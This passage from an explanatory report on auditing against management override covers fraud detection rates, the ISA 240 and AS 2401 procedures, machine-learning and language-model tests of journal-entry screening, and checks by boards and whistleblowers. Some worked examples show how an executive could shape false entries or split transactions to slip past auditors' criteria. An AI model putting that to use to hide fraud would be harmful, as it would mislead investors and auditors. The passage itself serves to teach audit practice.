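Frauds by executives in which override was the main weakness would make up about 3% of the sample (20% of 16%), or around 75 cases. If external auditors detected these at the same 2% rate as other frauds, they would have found one or two, which is too few to estimate a reliable detection rate for override.

### How much fraud nobody finds

Samples of known frauds cannot show how many stay hidden. In their 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues estimated the hidden share by treating Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment, an event that separates groups much as a researcher would by assigning them different treatments. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal, all of Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and investors examined their accounts with unusual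 suspicion. Companies with other auditors received less scrutiny.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The executives responsible could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they started, so it could not have deterred them. A difference between the groups should therefore reflect how much misconduct people found, and not how much executives committed. The calculation starts from a simple identity:

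share of companies exposed = share committing fraud × chance of exposure

Two assumptions make it possible to solve for the chance of exposure. The first is that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, so that the share committing fraud cancels out when one group's figure is divided by the other's. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, which makes their chance of exposure 1. Then:

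chance of exposure in normal times = share exposed among other companies ÷ share exposed among former Andersen clients

One measure was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, excluding simple clerical errors. The paper's totals imply that restatements revealed misstatements at 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a chance of exposure of about 0.34. For frauds exposed by auditors, the totals imply 7 cases among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the others, which gives 0.29. The researchers combined the two measures to get their best estimate, 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means about two-thirds of frauds stay hidden. Two broader measures gave higher chances of exposure, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement releases.

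The researchers checked the first assumption, which may seem doubtful given Andersen's reputation, by comparing the groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. They found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly worse. A somewhat higher share had misstatements that led to a restatement (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference could easily be chance. If it was real, correcting for it would raise the restatement estimate only from 0.34 to about 0.40. The groups also did not differ significantly in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

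The second assumption is almost certainly false, since some frauds must have escaped even this scrutiny. The true chance of exposure is then lower than the estimate, which is why the researchers treat one-third as an upper limit. But the estimate could also be too low, because new auditors nervous about taking on former Andersen clients might have demanded restatements over accounting they would have tolerated elsewhere. Some of the extra cases would then reflect stricter judgment. Many restatements involve no fraud, and even the lawsuits in the study are allegations that nobody proved in court.

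Together, the two papers give a rough idea of how often auditors publicly expose fraud at large companies. If a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose 16 of every 216 that do, auditors expose about 2.5% of all frauds. Using the 24% share from after July 2002 raises this to about 8%. That figure is somewhat too high because the 24% share excludes frauds that companies revealed themselves. Both estimates include fraud by employees other than executives and fraud unrelated to accounting, so they are not detection rates for management override.

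The Andersen experiment also suggests that auditors can find more fraud when they have reason to be suspicious. They exposed frauds at about 2% of the former Andersen clients and 0.6% of the other companies. The higher figure is based on only seven cases, but it fits the rise in auditors' share of discoveries after 2002.

### Whether control reports give a warning

Auditors who miss a fraud might still warn investors that a company's controls are too weak to prevent one. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of US public companies to report on their internal controls, and auditors of larger companies must also give an opinion on them. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined these reports at companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to control weaknesses. Only a minority had acknowledged the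 weaknesses while the misstatements were occurring, and the proportion fell over time. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to report them.

Global Compliance News reports that Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later examined a larger sample of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement.

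The sample included only companies whose accounts had turned out to be wrong, so the results don't show that control reports miss 80% of all weaknesses. If an auditor found a weakness and the company fixed it before any misstatement occurred, the company would not be in the sample. A restatement can also follow from an honest mistake about a difficult accounting rule. Still, for investors in these 659 companies, the absence of a reported weakness was little assurance that the accounts were right.

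Managers may also have had a reason not to report weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association, the same study found that restating companies were more likely to be penalized if they had previously reported weaknesses, even among cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. Reporting a weakness may have given investors and regulators grounds to argue that managers knew about the problem. An executive who is overriding controls has an even stronger reason to certify that they work.

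### Prevention and early correction

If an auditor finds a false entry before the accounts are published, the company can correct it, and there may be no restatement, lawsuit or SEC case. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes frauds caught this early, as well as those that nobody ever catches. Including the frauds that auditors stopped early would raise the auditors' detection rate, while including those that were never caught would lower it.

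Deterrence is even harder to measure. Suppose that 1,000 executives are tempted to falsify their accounts, and 900 decide against it because they expect an audit. The other 100 go ahead, and auditors catch five of them. A researcher who knew about all 100 frauds would calculate a detection rate of 5%, even though audits had prevented 90% of the frauds that would otherwise have happened. The 100 who went ahead would also tend to be the most confident of deceiving an auditor, so strong deterrence could make auditors look worse at detection.

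*Fraud Power Laws*, a theoretical paper on why a few frauds grow so large, describes a related way in which low detection could accompany effective prevention. In its model, leaving frauds below a certain size undetected can prevent large ones, provided that punishment rises steeply enough. The paper does not show that real audits achieve this.

ACFE's figures are some indirect evidence that audits limit fraud. Organisations with an external audit of their financial statements had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 12 months, compared with $150,000 and 15 months for those without one. But all 18 of the controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses, and a code of conduct was associated with a bigger reduction than an audit was. Organisations that adopt one control tend to adopt others and may be better run, so the audit itself may explain little of the difference.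 Every organisation in the sample had suffered a fraud, so the comparison also cannot show whether audits prevent fraud from happening.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that external auditors are rarely the first to expose the executive frauds that become public. Nobody knows what share of override auditors prevent, or detect and correct in private.

How much a person should rely on a clean audit opinion also depends on how common fraud is. Most public companies appear to publish accounts free of material fraud, so most clean opinions are right even if auditors seldom catch the exceptions. In a 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large US public companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 14%. Suppose that auditors expose 8% of these frauds and never accuse an honest company. Out of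 1,000 companies, 100 would be committing fraud and auditors would expose eight, leaving 92 frauds among 992 clean opinions. A clean opinion would then lower the probability that a company is committing fraud only from 10% to about 9.3%. If auditors exposed half of all frauds, the probability would fall to about 5.3%. The 10% already reflects whatever deterrence audits provide, so fraud might be much more common without them.

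## The three procedures auditors must perform against override

Auditors must test journal entries, review accounting estimates for bias and evaluate the purpose of unusual transactions, even if they believe management is honest. The IAASB sets out these procedures in paragraphs 28 and 47 to 52 of ISA 240, and the PCAOB does so in paragraphs .58 to .67A of AS 2401. None of the procedures depends on the company's controls having worked. An executive who bypasses an approval to inflate profit still has to change a figure somewhere, and the auditor looks for that change.

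### Journal entries

The auditor starts with a list of every journal entry and adjustment made during the year, then selects few enough that the audit team can examine the documents behind each one.

Both boards require auditors to ask the people who process entries whether they know of anything inappropriate or unusual. At WorldCom, a private conversation with one of the employees who refused to make false entries might have exposed the fraud. But the manager who posted the first false entry could honestly have told an auditor that she had seen nothing wrong.

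The auditor also has to establish that the list is complete, commonly by checking that its entries explain the change in each account. Suppose the equipment account rose from $40 million to $47.9 million over the year, but the listed entries add up to an increase of only $6.5 million. The list is then missing entries worth $1.4 million. The auditor should also compare the ledger with the draft accounts, because some top-side adjustments never enter the ledger.

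This arithmetic checks only the amounts. The totals would still agree if someone changed an entry's date or the name of the person who posted it, or removed two entries that cancelled each other out. The IAASB therefore says auditors may need to consider whether the data kept its integrity at every stage of processing. To reduce the risk of manipulation, auditors can extract the data directly from the company's systems instead of accepting a file from the finance department.

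Auditors then select entries that have the characteristics of fraud. Both boards list entries:

- in unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts
- by people who do not normally make entries
- at or after the end of the period, with little or no explanation
- without account numbers
- in round numbers, or with the same final digits

The IAASB adds warning signs about access, such as entries by people with administrator rights and payments made by employees who have left or changed jobs. Auditors must select some entries from the end of the reporting period, when false entries are common, and decide whether to test the rest of the period as well.

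For each selected entry, the auditor examines the supporting documents and asks what business reason it had.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company posts 200,000 journal entries in a year, and five of them are false and add $6 million to profit. An accountant posted those five on the finance chief's orders, in the first week of January after the books had closed, using round amounts and no descriptions.

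The auditor searches the ledger for five characteristics. There are 600 entries in accounts that hardly anyone uses, 450 by people who rarely post, 900 posted after the close, 5,200 with little or no description, and 1,400 in exact multiples of $10,000. Some entries have more than one of these characteristics, though none has more than three:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Whole ledger | 200,000 |
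| At least one characteristic | 7,850 |
| At least two characteristics | 630 |
| Three characteristics | 70 |
| No adequate support | 5 |

Examining the 7,850 entries at an hour each would take one person about four years. The auditor instead examines the 70 entries with three characteristics and finds good explanations for 65 of them, such as year-end bonuses and corrections of earlier mistakes. About 93% of the selected entries are legitimate, but the auditor catches all five false ones.

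A finance chief who knew the criteria could hide false entries much better. To add $3 million to profit, they could have the usual accountant move costs from busy expense accounts to a busy asset account in 60 entries averaging $50,000. The entries would occur throughout the year, in amounts such as $48,730, and have plausible descriptions. They would have none of the five characteristics, so they would be among the roughly 192,000 entries that the auditor never examines. HealthSouth's staff similarly kept their false entries small. If the auditor also tested 25 random entries from this group, the chance of including even one of the 60 would be about 0.8%.

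The scheme would still leave some evidence. The accountant might mention the transfers if the auditor asked, and expenses would be $3 million lower than expected for the company's level of activity. But the search of the ledger would probably not find the scheme.

According to the IAASB, automated processing may reduce accidental errors, but managers can still override it, for example by changing the amounts that a system posts automatically. Such changes may leave little or no visible evidence, and an auditor who looks only at manual entries would miss them.

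### What auditors get wrong

Many auditors fall short of the procedure in that example. In the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a publication aimed mainly at auditors of smaller public companies, staff report that they continue to find a large number of deficiencies in journal-entry testing. They describe five common ones:

- The auditor did not learn how the company prepares its accounts and controls its entries.
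- The auditor did not identify and select entries that addressed the risk of fraud.
- The auditor did not test whether the list of entries was complete.
- The auditor drew up fraud criteria, then tested none of the entries that met them, or only some of them without a good reason.
- The auditor could not show a good reason for the criteria, including how they treated manual and automated entries.

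The staff give no figures for how often each occurs. Any of them could let even a careless executive escape detection. In the example, an auditor who did not check that the list of entries was complete might receive one without the five false entries. An auditor who examined a random 20 of the 70 selected entries would have a 17.5% chance of missing all five.

The PCAOB staff also describe good practices at some firms. Some bring in IT specialists to help test completeness and work out which entries are manual. Others use software to select entries, and require the audit team to consult colleagues if it does not test every entry selected.

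### Whether software chooses better entries

Rule-based tests like the one in the example produce long lists, and researchers have tried to shorten them with machine learning. Internal auditors have a similar problem with software that checks transactions continuously. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (2025) notes that this software often generates so many exceptions that auditors do not know which to investigate.

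Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditCopilot*, compared several methods on 5,000 entries from an invented ledger, 50 of which were anomalies. One was Isolation Forest, a statistical method that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. The others were language models, which received each entry along with summary statistics about the ledger and Isolation Forest's verdict. These are some of the results:

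| Method | Anomalies caught | False positives | Share of flagged entries that were anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

Mistral 8B, a small model from 2024, missed two anomalies but would have saved the auditor from examining 930 legitimate entries. Newer models may do better.

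However, the test is weak evidence that the rules would catch a careful executive. The ledger came from *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026), a study written in 2024. Its four rules selected the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries recorded at least ten days late, and entries made at night or on weekends. The researchers then built their anomalies around the same rules, for example by changing the account and user on some of the largest entries, so the rules' perfect score reflects how the data was made. An executive who stayed below the thresholds and posted during office hours would not resemble these anomalies.

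Kadir and colleagues also tested the models on a real ledger, but nobody knew which of its entries were improper. They used rule-based tests to label the anomalies, so the results measure how well the models agreed with the rules, not how well the models found fraud.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*. They looked at which kinds of anomaly, and how many, an auditor would see in the first 100 items on a ranked list. They planted five kinds in the ledgers of four real companies, the largest with 279,975 postings. These were extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, previously unused accounts, previously unused contra accounts (the account on the other side of the posting), and unusual pairs of accounts.

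On the largest ledger, three of the nine methods that worked without labelled examples averaged 98 anomalies in their first 100 postings, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single kind, postings to never-used accounts. Another method found only 34 anomalies, but they were of at least two kinds. An auditor who chose software by its hit rate would have picked one of the first three and left most of the other risks untested.

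All nine methods were poor at finding never-used contra accounts, and the best result on any ledger was 15%. The researchers traced this to how they had encoded the data. Each account had its own column, which made a new one stand out, but most contra accounts did not. A technical choice that the audit team might never notice can therefore determine which frauds the software can find.

Gronewald and colleagues also used an invented ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalies of eight kinds. For each of five methods, at least 96 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate ones in rarely used accounts, such as those for wages and rent. Twenty of the anomalies were payment entries that referred to an unrelated transaction. Even a model trained on labelled examples ranked none of these in its top 1,000, because it looked at each entry on its own. When the researchers compared each payment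 with the transaction it was supposed to settle, all 20 appeared in the top 1,000.

Software did help by ranking the entries that a rule flagged. Only about 2.5% of the entries made on weekends or outside working hours were anomalies, but the share was 23% among the 100 that the best method ranked highest. Feedback from a simulated auditor also helped, raising the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40 to 68. Nearly all of the additional anomalies were of kinds already being found, since the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

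The results suggest that machine learning can save auditors a lot of work on false positives, and that they should keep using rules and comparisons between records alongside it. They do not show that it catches more override, because the researchers planted anomalies that looked unusual, whereas an executive who knows about the software will try to make false entries look ordinary. Other studies, including *Manual Journal Entry Testing* (2025), have used real manual entries. That paper combined text analysis with numerical indicators at a multinational company and reports success at identifying potentially high-risk entries, though these were not confirmed as fraud.

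### Accounting estimates

In a retrospective review, auditors compare last year's estimates with actual results and check whether the errors are mostly in the same direction. Examining documents may not expose a biased estimate, but later results often show whether it was right.

Suppose a company made these five estimates of future costs last year, in millions of dollars:

| Estimate | Recorded | Actual cost | Shortfall |
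|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who will not pay | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Warranty claims | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Legal settlements | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Product returns | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Unsaleable stock | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 12.7 | 15.2 | 2.5 |

Any one of these shortfalls could be an honest mistake, but all five made last year's profit look higher. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The auditor should be suspicious, but this isn't proof, because about 31 in 1,000 honest companies would show the same pattern by luck. The errors may also not be independent, because a recession could increase unpaid bills, returns and unsaleable stock at the same time.

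The review is mainly meant to inform the auditor's work on the current year. The PCAOB says it is not meant to question the judgments the auditor made last year with the information then available. Suppose this year's five estimates total $13.4 million, and the auditor considers any total from $13 million to $17 million reasonable. Each estimate might be acceptable by itself, but together they are $1.6 million below the middle of the range, in the same direction as last year's errors. When auditors find signs of possible bias, the IAASB requires them to re-evaluate the estimates as a whole.

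Auditors can also find signs of bias in how managers reached a figure. The IAASB's examples include changing a method or an important assumption when circumstances have not changed, and inappropriately adjusting a model's output. If the bias may be intentional, the auditor can bring in someone with forensic skills to interview staff and read internal communications.

A finance chief who expects the review could set the legal estimate $3 million too low and the other four slightly too high, so that only one of the five errors would raise profit. The auditor would have to consider the size of the errors as well as their direction. Executives may also smooth profits by setting aside too much in good years and releasing the excess in bad ones. They would look cautious in a review of one good year, and the pattern would appear only over several years.

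Some estimates have no outcome to compare them with. For example, a company may value goodwill based on the cash it expects to receive over the next 20 years. The IAASB allows auditors to use a later re-estimate instead, but that figure also comes from management. Even an actual outcome may be partly under management's control, since executives could delay settling a lawsuit until the audit is over.

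### Significant unusual transactions

Some frauds use a real transaction, with a signed contract and a correct journal entry. Auditors therefore have to ask why the company entered into any significant transaction that is outside its normal business or otherwise looks unusual. The PCAOB refers to transactions that are unusual in their timing, size or nature. Auditors find these transactions by questioning managers and staff, reading board minutes and testing journal entries.

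Suppose a software company sells $12 million of licences on 28 December to a firm founded in October that has $300,000 in assets. The customer has 18 months to pay. The sale lifts the year's profit just above the threshold for executive bonuses.

Under AS 2401, the auditor should read the documents, check whether they fit management's explanation, and find out whether the transaction went through the company's normal approval process. The auditor should also evaluate whether the other party can afford its obligations. In the example, the contract may be in order and the chief executive may have approved it. But a firm with $300,000 in assets can't pay $12 million without outside money, and it has no obvious use for so many licences. The auditor would want to know who owns the firm, and whether the software company or one of its executives is providing the money.

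The auditor then evaluates whether the business purpose, or the lack of one, suggests fraud. The PCAOB's warning signs include needless complexity, related parties, a transaction that lets the company reach a financial target, and one made just before year-end and reversed soon after. Both standard setters also list management caring more about how to account for a transaction than about its economic substance. The auditor also considers whether management has discussed the transaction with the company's board or audit committee.

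Approval is relatively weak evidence here, because the executives who benefit may be the ones who approve the deal. Evidence about the other party is harder to fake. When a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk, the PCAOB says auditors should consider asking the other party to confirm the terms, including whether there is a side agreement. If the small firm replied that it could return the licences in February for a full refund, the auditor would know the company should probably not have recorded the sale.

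The procedure fails if the auditor doesn't notice the transaction. Executives could split the $12 million into 40 sales of $300,000, each of which would look like ordinary business. They could also choose a partner that is able to pay and willing to lie about a side agreement. Auditors also rely on judgment to assess a transaction's business purpose, so a clever executive may be able to invent a convincing one.

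### Unpredictable procedures

Executives can prepare for any of these procedures if they know what the auditor will do, as WorldCom's staff did after seeing Andersen's plans. Paragraph 43 of ISA 240 therefore requires auditors to include an element of unpredictability in the nature, timing and extent of their work. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* (2010), now AS 2301, contains a similar rule.

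The PCAOB's examples include testing accounts normally considered too small or low-risk to examine, selecting items below the usual size, changing the timing of tests, arriving unannounced, and visiting different locations from year to year. The IAASB adds using different sampling methods and running anomaly detection on every item in an account.

Even a little unpredictability can make a repeated fraud risky. Suppose an executive pays false invoices every year, keeping them below the size that the auditor examines. If there is a one in four chance each year that the auditor looks at smaller payments and finds the fraud, the chance of discovery over four years is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%, compared with 25% for an executive who does it only once. That risk may deter some people, but it will not stop someone who expects the company to collapse without the fraud.

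Neither board specifies how much unpredictability is enough, and the IAASB leaves the extent to professional judgment. An auditor could add one surprise visit to a minor warehouse and claim to have complied. A surprise test also loses much of its value if the audit team has to request the data from management weeks in advance.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The IAASB's 2025 revision of ISA 240 kept the three procedures but requires more work on journal entries. Auditors must now obtain evidence that the population of entries is complete, which the previous version did not explicitly require. They must also determine whether they need to test entries from the rest of the year, whereas before they only had to consider whether to do so.

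According to the IAASB's explanation of its decisions, some commenters on the draft pointed out that auditors would have to obtain evidence about the completeness of entries for the whole period but would only be required to select entries from the end of it. The final standard keeps this difference. There is a reasonable case for it, since an auditor needs a reliable list of March's entries to decide sensibly whether to test them.

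The standard now covers unpredictability under its own heading and applies it to the auditor's responses to fraud risks generally. Commenters asked whether auditors would need to do something unpredictable about every fraud risk, and the standard does not state that they must.

The IAASB also added paragraph 54, which requires auditors to stand back at the end and evaluate whether their assessment of the fraud risks is still appropriate and whether they have enough evidence. The board originally thought this unnecessary because other standards had similar requirements. It changed its mind partly because fraud is complex and can affect the accounts as a whole.

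The revision also changes what readers learn from the audit report. Auditors who report key audit matters, the issues that mattered most in the audit, must now clearly label any that relate to fraud. The IAASB dropped a proposal to make auditors state when no key audit matters related to fraud, after commenters warned that readers might take such a statement as more assurance than an audit provides.

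These changes should help with some of the failures that inspectors find, particularly unchecked lists of entries, but they don't give auditors a new way to recognise a false entry that looks normal.

### Traces, complete records and independent expectations

In each of the three procedures, the auditor looks for traces of an override. An order given in a private conversation leaves nothing to inspect, but the false profit that results has to appear in an entry, an estimate or a transaction. To find it, the auditor needs a complete record and an independent expectation of what that record should contain.

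Even with a complete record, auditors need a reliable basis for judging what is normal. At WorldCom, Andersen relied on figures that the executives had already falsified. An estimate of line costs based on network traffic and other carriers' bills would have been much harder for the executives to influence.

The same problem affects software that learns what is normal from the ledger. If staff have posted similar false entries every month for years, the software may treat them as routine. Expectations are more useful when they are based on information from outside the finance department's records, such as the number of warranty claims customers make or the account balance the company's bank reports.

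An independent expectation is not enough either if someone can remove entries from the record. The IAASB's list of possible signs of fraud includes managers denying auditors access to important electronic files or IT staff, and audit logs that someone has switched off. If a log was off for a week in January, the auditor cannot use it to determine whether anyone made suspicious entries that week.

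## Checks on executives by boards, internal auditors and employees

A control can restrain an executive only if someone the executive cannot command or dismiss operates it or sees its results. The two-approval rule fails this test because both approvers work for the chief executive, and adding a third from the same staff would not help. Suppose instead that the company's bank sends a monthly list of payments to new suppliers directly to an outside director, who has an accountant check some of the payments. The chief executive could still order the $400,000 payment, but it would appear on the director's list.

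Under the PCAOB's first standard on auditing internal control, which AS 2201 has since replaced, a control was also deficient if the person performing it lacked "the necessary authority" to do so effectively (SEC, *PCAOB Rulemaking*, 2004). By that definition, a junior accountant's review of the finance chief's journal entries may be a deficient control even if it covers every entry.

Executives can also apply pressure without dismissing anyone. They may set a person's pay or budget, decide what information that person receives or, as at WorldCom, give the work to someone more compliant. Cynthia Cooper's discovery of WorldCom's false entries had an effect partly because she could take it to the board's audit committee and to KPMG, neither of which was controlled by the finance chief, Scott Sullivan.

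### The AICPA's advice to audit committees

The AICPA's *Management override of internal controls* (2005) advises audit committees on how to deal with the problem. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Audit Committee Package* (2017), from a public water agency in California, reprints the lightly revised 2016 edition. It claims that senior managers who got round seemingly sound controls were behind most of the catastrophic corporate frauds of the past 50 years. The guidance gives no figures for this claim, and it represents the views of a task force rather than an official standard. It recommends six actions:

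1. Stay sceptical. Committee members should set aside any belief in management's honesty, because the task force thinks those who override controls are mostly "good executives gone bad".
2. Understand the business, including what drives its earnings and how bonuses or share options might tempt managers to falsify them.
3. Brainstorm about how executives could commit and hide a fraud, at least partly without management in the room.
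4. Use the code of conduct to assess the company's culture, for example through surveys of employees.
5. Cultivate a strong whistleblower programme.
6. Build a network of information that extends beyond senior management to internal auditors, external auditors, the committee that sets executives' pay, and key employees.

The network is useful because an executive has to keep a false story consistent across everyone in it. If the finance chief tells the committee that warranty costs have fallen, but the head of customer service says complaints have doubled, the committee has a reason to investigate the warranty estimate, even if nobody has accused the finance chief of anything.

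Directors who understand the business can also help prevent override. The AICPA suggests that challenging an unrealistic budget early may deter managers from falsifying results to meet it. At WorldCom, well-informed directors might have asked how the ratio of line costs to revenue stayed near 42% when operating managers were reporting that they could not cut costs enough.

How well the advice works depends heavily on the people who follow it. A committee could hold the brainstorming session, record it in the minutes, and then accept every explanation the chief executive offers.

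### The legal powers of audit committees

US law gives the audit committees of listed companies some power to act on their suspicions. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, the committee appoints, pays and oversees the external auditor, and settles any disagreement between the auditor and management over financial reporting. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate.

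Each member must be an independent director. This means they may not accept consulting, advisory or other compensatory fees from the company, apart from their pay as a director, or be affiliated with the company or a subsidiary. Stock exchanges must bar companies that do not comply, after giving them a chance to correct the problem.

Putting an independent committee in charge of the auditor weakens one incentive to stay quiet, the fear of losing the client. The auditor can then take objections about the accounts to the committee, instead of having to challenge a finance chief who has the power to replace it.

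However, the legal test covers fees and affiliation, not friendship, gratitude or a wish to stay on the board. A chief executive with influence over nominations can recruit directors who are unlikely to ask hard questions, and one who controls a majority of shareholder votes may be able to replace those who do. Directors also get much of their information from the executives they oversee. ASIS International's *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006) blames "huge fraud losses" on deference to management and on directors' reluctance or inability to look into overrides. The article, from a trade publication, offers this as a judgment and does not measure how often such deference occurs.

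### What AS 2201 requires

Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, an auditor of internal control must evaluate the company's control environment, including whether the board or audit committee understands financial reporting and actually oversees it. The auditor must also test any company-wide controls that are important to the opinion. These may include controls over management override, such as measures that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results.

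The standard distinguishes controls by their precision. Some, such as a good ethical culture, affect the chance of a misstatement only indirectly. Others are precise enough to prevent or catch a material misstatement by themselves. For example, a committee whose own adviser examines every late adjustment above $1 million might catch a large false entry, but one that only listens to the finance chief's quarterly presentation probably would not.

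Ineffective oversight by the audit committee and fraud of any size by senior management are both indicators of a material weakness. An auditor who concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing. The auditor should obtain a written statement from management describing any fraud that involves senior managers. If management refuses, the auditor should withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

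These requirements still put auditors in an awkward position, because reporting weak oversight means criticising the committee that hired them. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Minutes and interviews can show that directors met and asked questions, but not whether they would stand up to a chief executive in a crisis. The written statement offers even less protection against a dishonest executive, who can sign a false one.

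### Internal auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors work inside the company all year and may know its systems much better than an external auditor. The AICPA's guidance says they should be responsible primarily to the audit committee. In a strong arrangement, the committee may also oversee their budget, hiring, evaluation and training, and should make the final decision on dismissing or transferring senior internal auditors. The head of internal audit should meet privately with the committee at every committee meeting. The guidance's suggested questions include what internal audit does about override and whether anything has changed its assessment of the risk.

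The Inland Empire Utilities Agency has adopted many of these arrangements. Its audit committee consists of two directors, advised by an outside financial expert who has no vote. The committee appraises the head of internal audit and makes recommendations to the board on that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. It also reviews the department's budget and asks about any restrictions on its work or its access to information. A general manager who wanted to remove a troublesome head of internal audit would therefore have to persuade the committee and the board.

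If management controls the budget instead, it can weaken internal audit without blocking an investigation. A finance chief could cut the department from ten people to four and ask them to spend the year checking travel expenses. Their reports might be excellent, but nobody would have time to examine top-side entries. At WorldCom, Cooper reported to both Sullivan and the audit committee, so the executive who asked her to postpone the audit was also one of her bosses.

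Career ambitions can have a similar effect. According to another AICPA paper in the agency's package, one measure of internal audit's quality is its reputation as a source of talent for other departments. The paper describes companies that rotate promising employees through internal audit for a fixed period. Rotation may well attract better staff, but an internal auditor who hopes to join the finance department next year has a reason not to antagonise the finance chief.

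AS 2201 gives companies some incentive to protect internal auditors' independence. External auditors can reduce their own work by using that of internal auditors, but they should not use it if the internal auditors' objectivity is low, however competent they are.

### Reporting channels that bypass management

Executives usually need help from employees to override a control, and those employees can report it. Tips expose more frauds than any other source. In Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Management Override Of Internal Controls, Whistleblower Issues*, AICPA vice president John Morrow said a hotline was the leading method of catching fraud by management. Section 10A requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously.

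The AICPA considers it essential that every complaint about senior management goes to the audit committee automatically, without anyone at the company filtering it. It also recommends that internal auditors test whether this happens. They could, for instance, submit a trial complaint that names the finance chief and check whether it reaches the committee. The AICPA adds that opening a hotline to suppliers, customers and others can increase reports by about 50%.

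The route a complaint takes can matter as much as employees' willingness to speak. Suppose eight employees know about a false entry, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that the committee receives at least one report is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. If a company lawyer reads each complaint first and passes on half of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If the complaints go to the executive responsible for the entry, the chance is close to zero. Fear of the same boss could also silence all eight employees, so the real chance may be lower in every case.

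WorldCom's British staff ran into this problem when Andersen took their complaint about the accruals to the executives responsible.

In ACFE's 2016 survey, whistleblowers who reported an executive or upper manager most often went to the board or audit committee (22.2%), followed by law enforcement or a regulator (20.4%). Another 18.5% reported to an executive. When the perpetrator worked in another department, whistleblowers commonly went to direct supervisors and executives. ACFE suggests that fear of retaliation may explain the difference.

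### Certification and the ban on misleading auditors

US law also makes it riskier for executives to deceive these people. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directs the SEC to require chief executives and chief financial officers to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors and audit committee about any fraud involving managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls.

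Section 906 requires a further certificate, with criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

Certification gives an honest chief executive a strong reason to question the finance chief before signing. It does much less to expose a chief executive who is hiding fraud, because that same person signs the certification. Prosecutors also have to prove that the executive knew the report was wrong.

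The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) bars officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an external auditor. The rule applies if they knew, or should have known, that succeeding could make the financial statements materially misleading, so it covers failed attempts and some negligent conduct. The SEC's examples include bribes, misleading legal analyses, threats to cancel the audit contract, and attempts to remove an audit partner for objecting to the accounts.

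Someone outside the company can act under an executive's direction. If a finance chief persuades a customer to send the auditor a false confirmation, the customer may have broken the rule too. But the SEC declined to extend the rule to people who mislead internal auditors, because Congress had written the underlying law to protect the external audit. An executive who lied only to someone in Cooper's position would not break this rule, although the lie might break others.

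### The auditor's duty to report illegal acts

Section 10A also requires an external auditor that finds evidence of a possible illegal act to determine whether one is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then inform the appropriate level of management and make sure that the audit committee knows.

The auditor must report directly to the full board if it concludes that three conditions hold:

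- The illegal act has a material effect on the accounts.
- Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made it do so.
- This failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.

The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy, it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report says.

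This duty helps only when an auditor has already found a possible illegal act, and an auditor who never gets access to the ledger may have none to report. The three conditions also leave a lot of room for judgment, and a company that takes appropriate action in time can keep the matter from reaching the SEC under this procedure. Congress created the duty in 1995, so it was already law when Andersen missed WorldCom's false entries.

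### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

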